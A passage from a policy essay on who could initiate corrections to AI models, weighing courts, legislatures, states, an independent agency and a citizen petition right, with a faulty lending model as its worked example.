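Private negotiations give small companies a better reason to worry. The accord's six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and their smaller competitors are not included. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories had already objected that summer to a federal rulebook the government was not making public. The government could respond to them by publishing drafts of the standards and inviting comments.

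### Who else could start a correction

Under most of these designs, the executive or the company takes the first step. Courts could take it if the law let more people sue. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in already accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer-crime law. Judges can demand evidence from both sides but cannot watch for faults themselves.

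A legislature is too slow to manage an emergency, but it can decide who manages one and for how long. It could require its own approval for any order lasting more than a month. It could also share the power of appointment with the executive. Under California's SB 1047, the governor and the legislature would have chosen a nine-member board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

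States could also create a power to correct models, if Congress lets them. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would have barred them from adding duties on audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. Without that change, a state could lose the means to act when the federal government does not.

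An independent agency would be better suited to regular oversight. If its leaders served fixed terms and came from both parties, a president would find it harder to control its decisions. It could also employ the technical staff that Toner thinks the government needs. But it would still be open to regulatory capture, so the law would need to require it to answer outsiders.

None of these designs gives people affected by a model a formal right to start a correction. A law could let them petition an agency, require the agency to give a reasoned answer within 30 days, and let them appeal to a court if it refused. Fifty people whom a lender had turned down could then submit their letters together. The letters would be enough to justify a demand for the lending records, which the applicants cannot obtain themselves, but they would not prove that the model was faulty, because people who got a loan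 have no reason to complain. If the records revealed the faulty rule, a financial regulator could order the lender to stop using the model for loan decisions until the model passed a test, while everyone else could keep using the underlying model.
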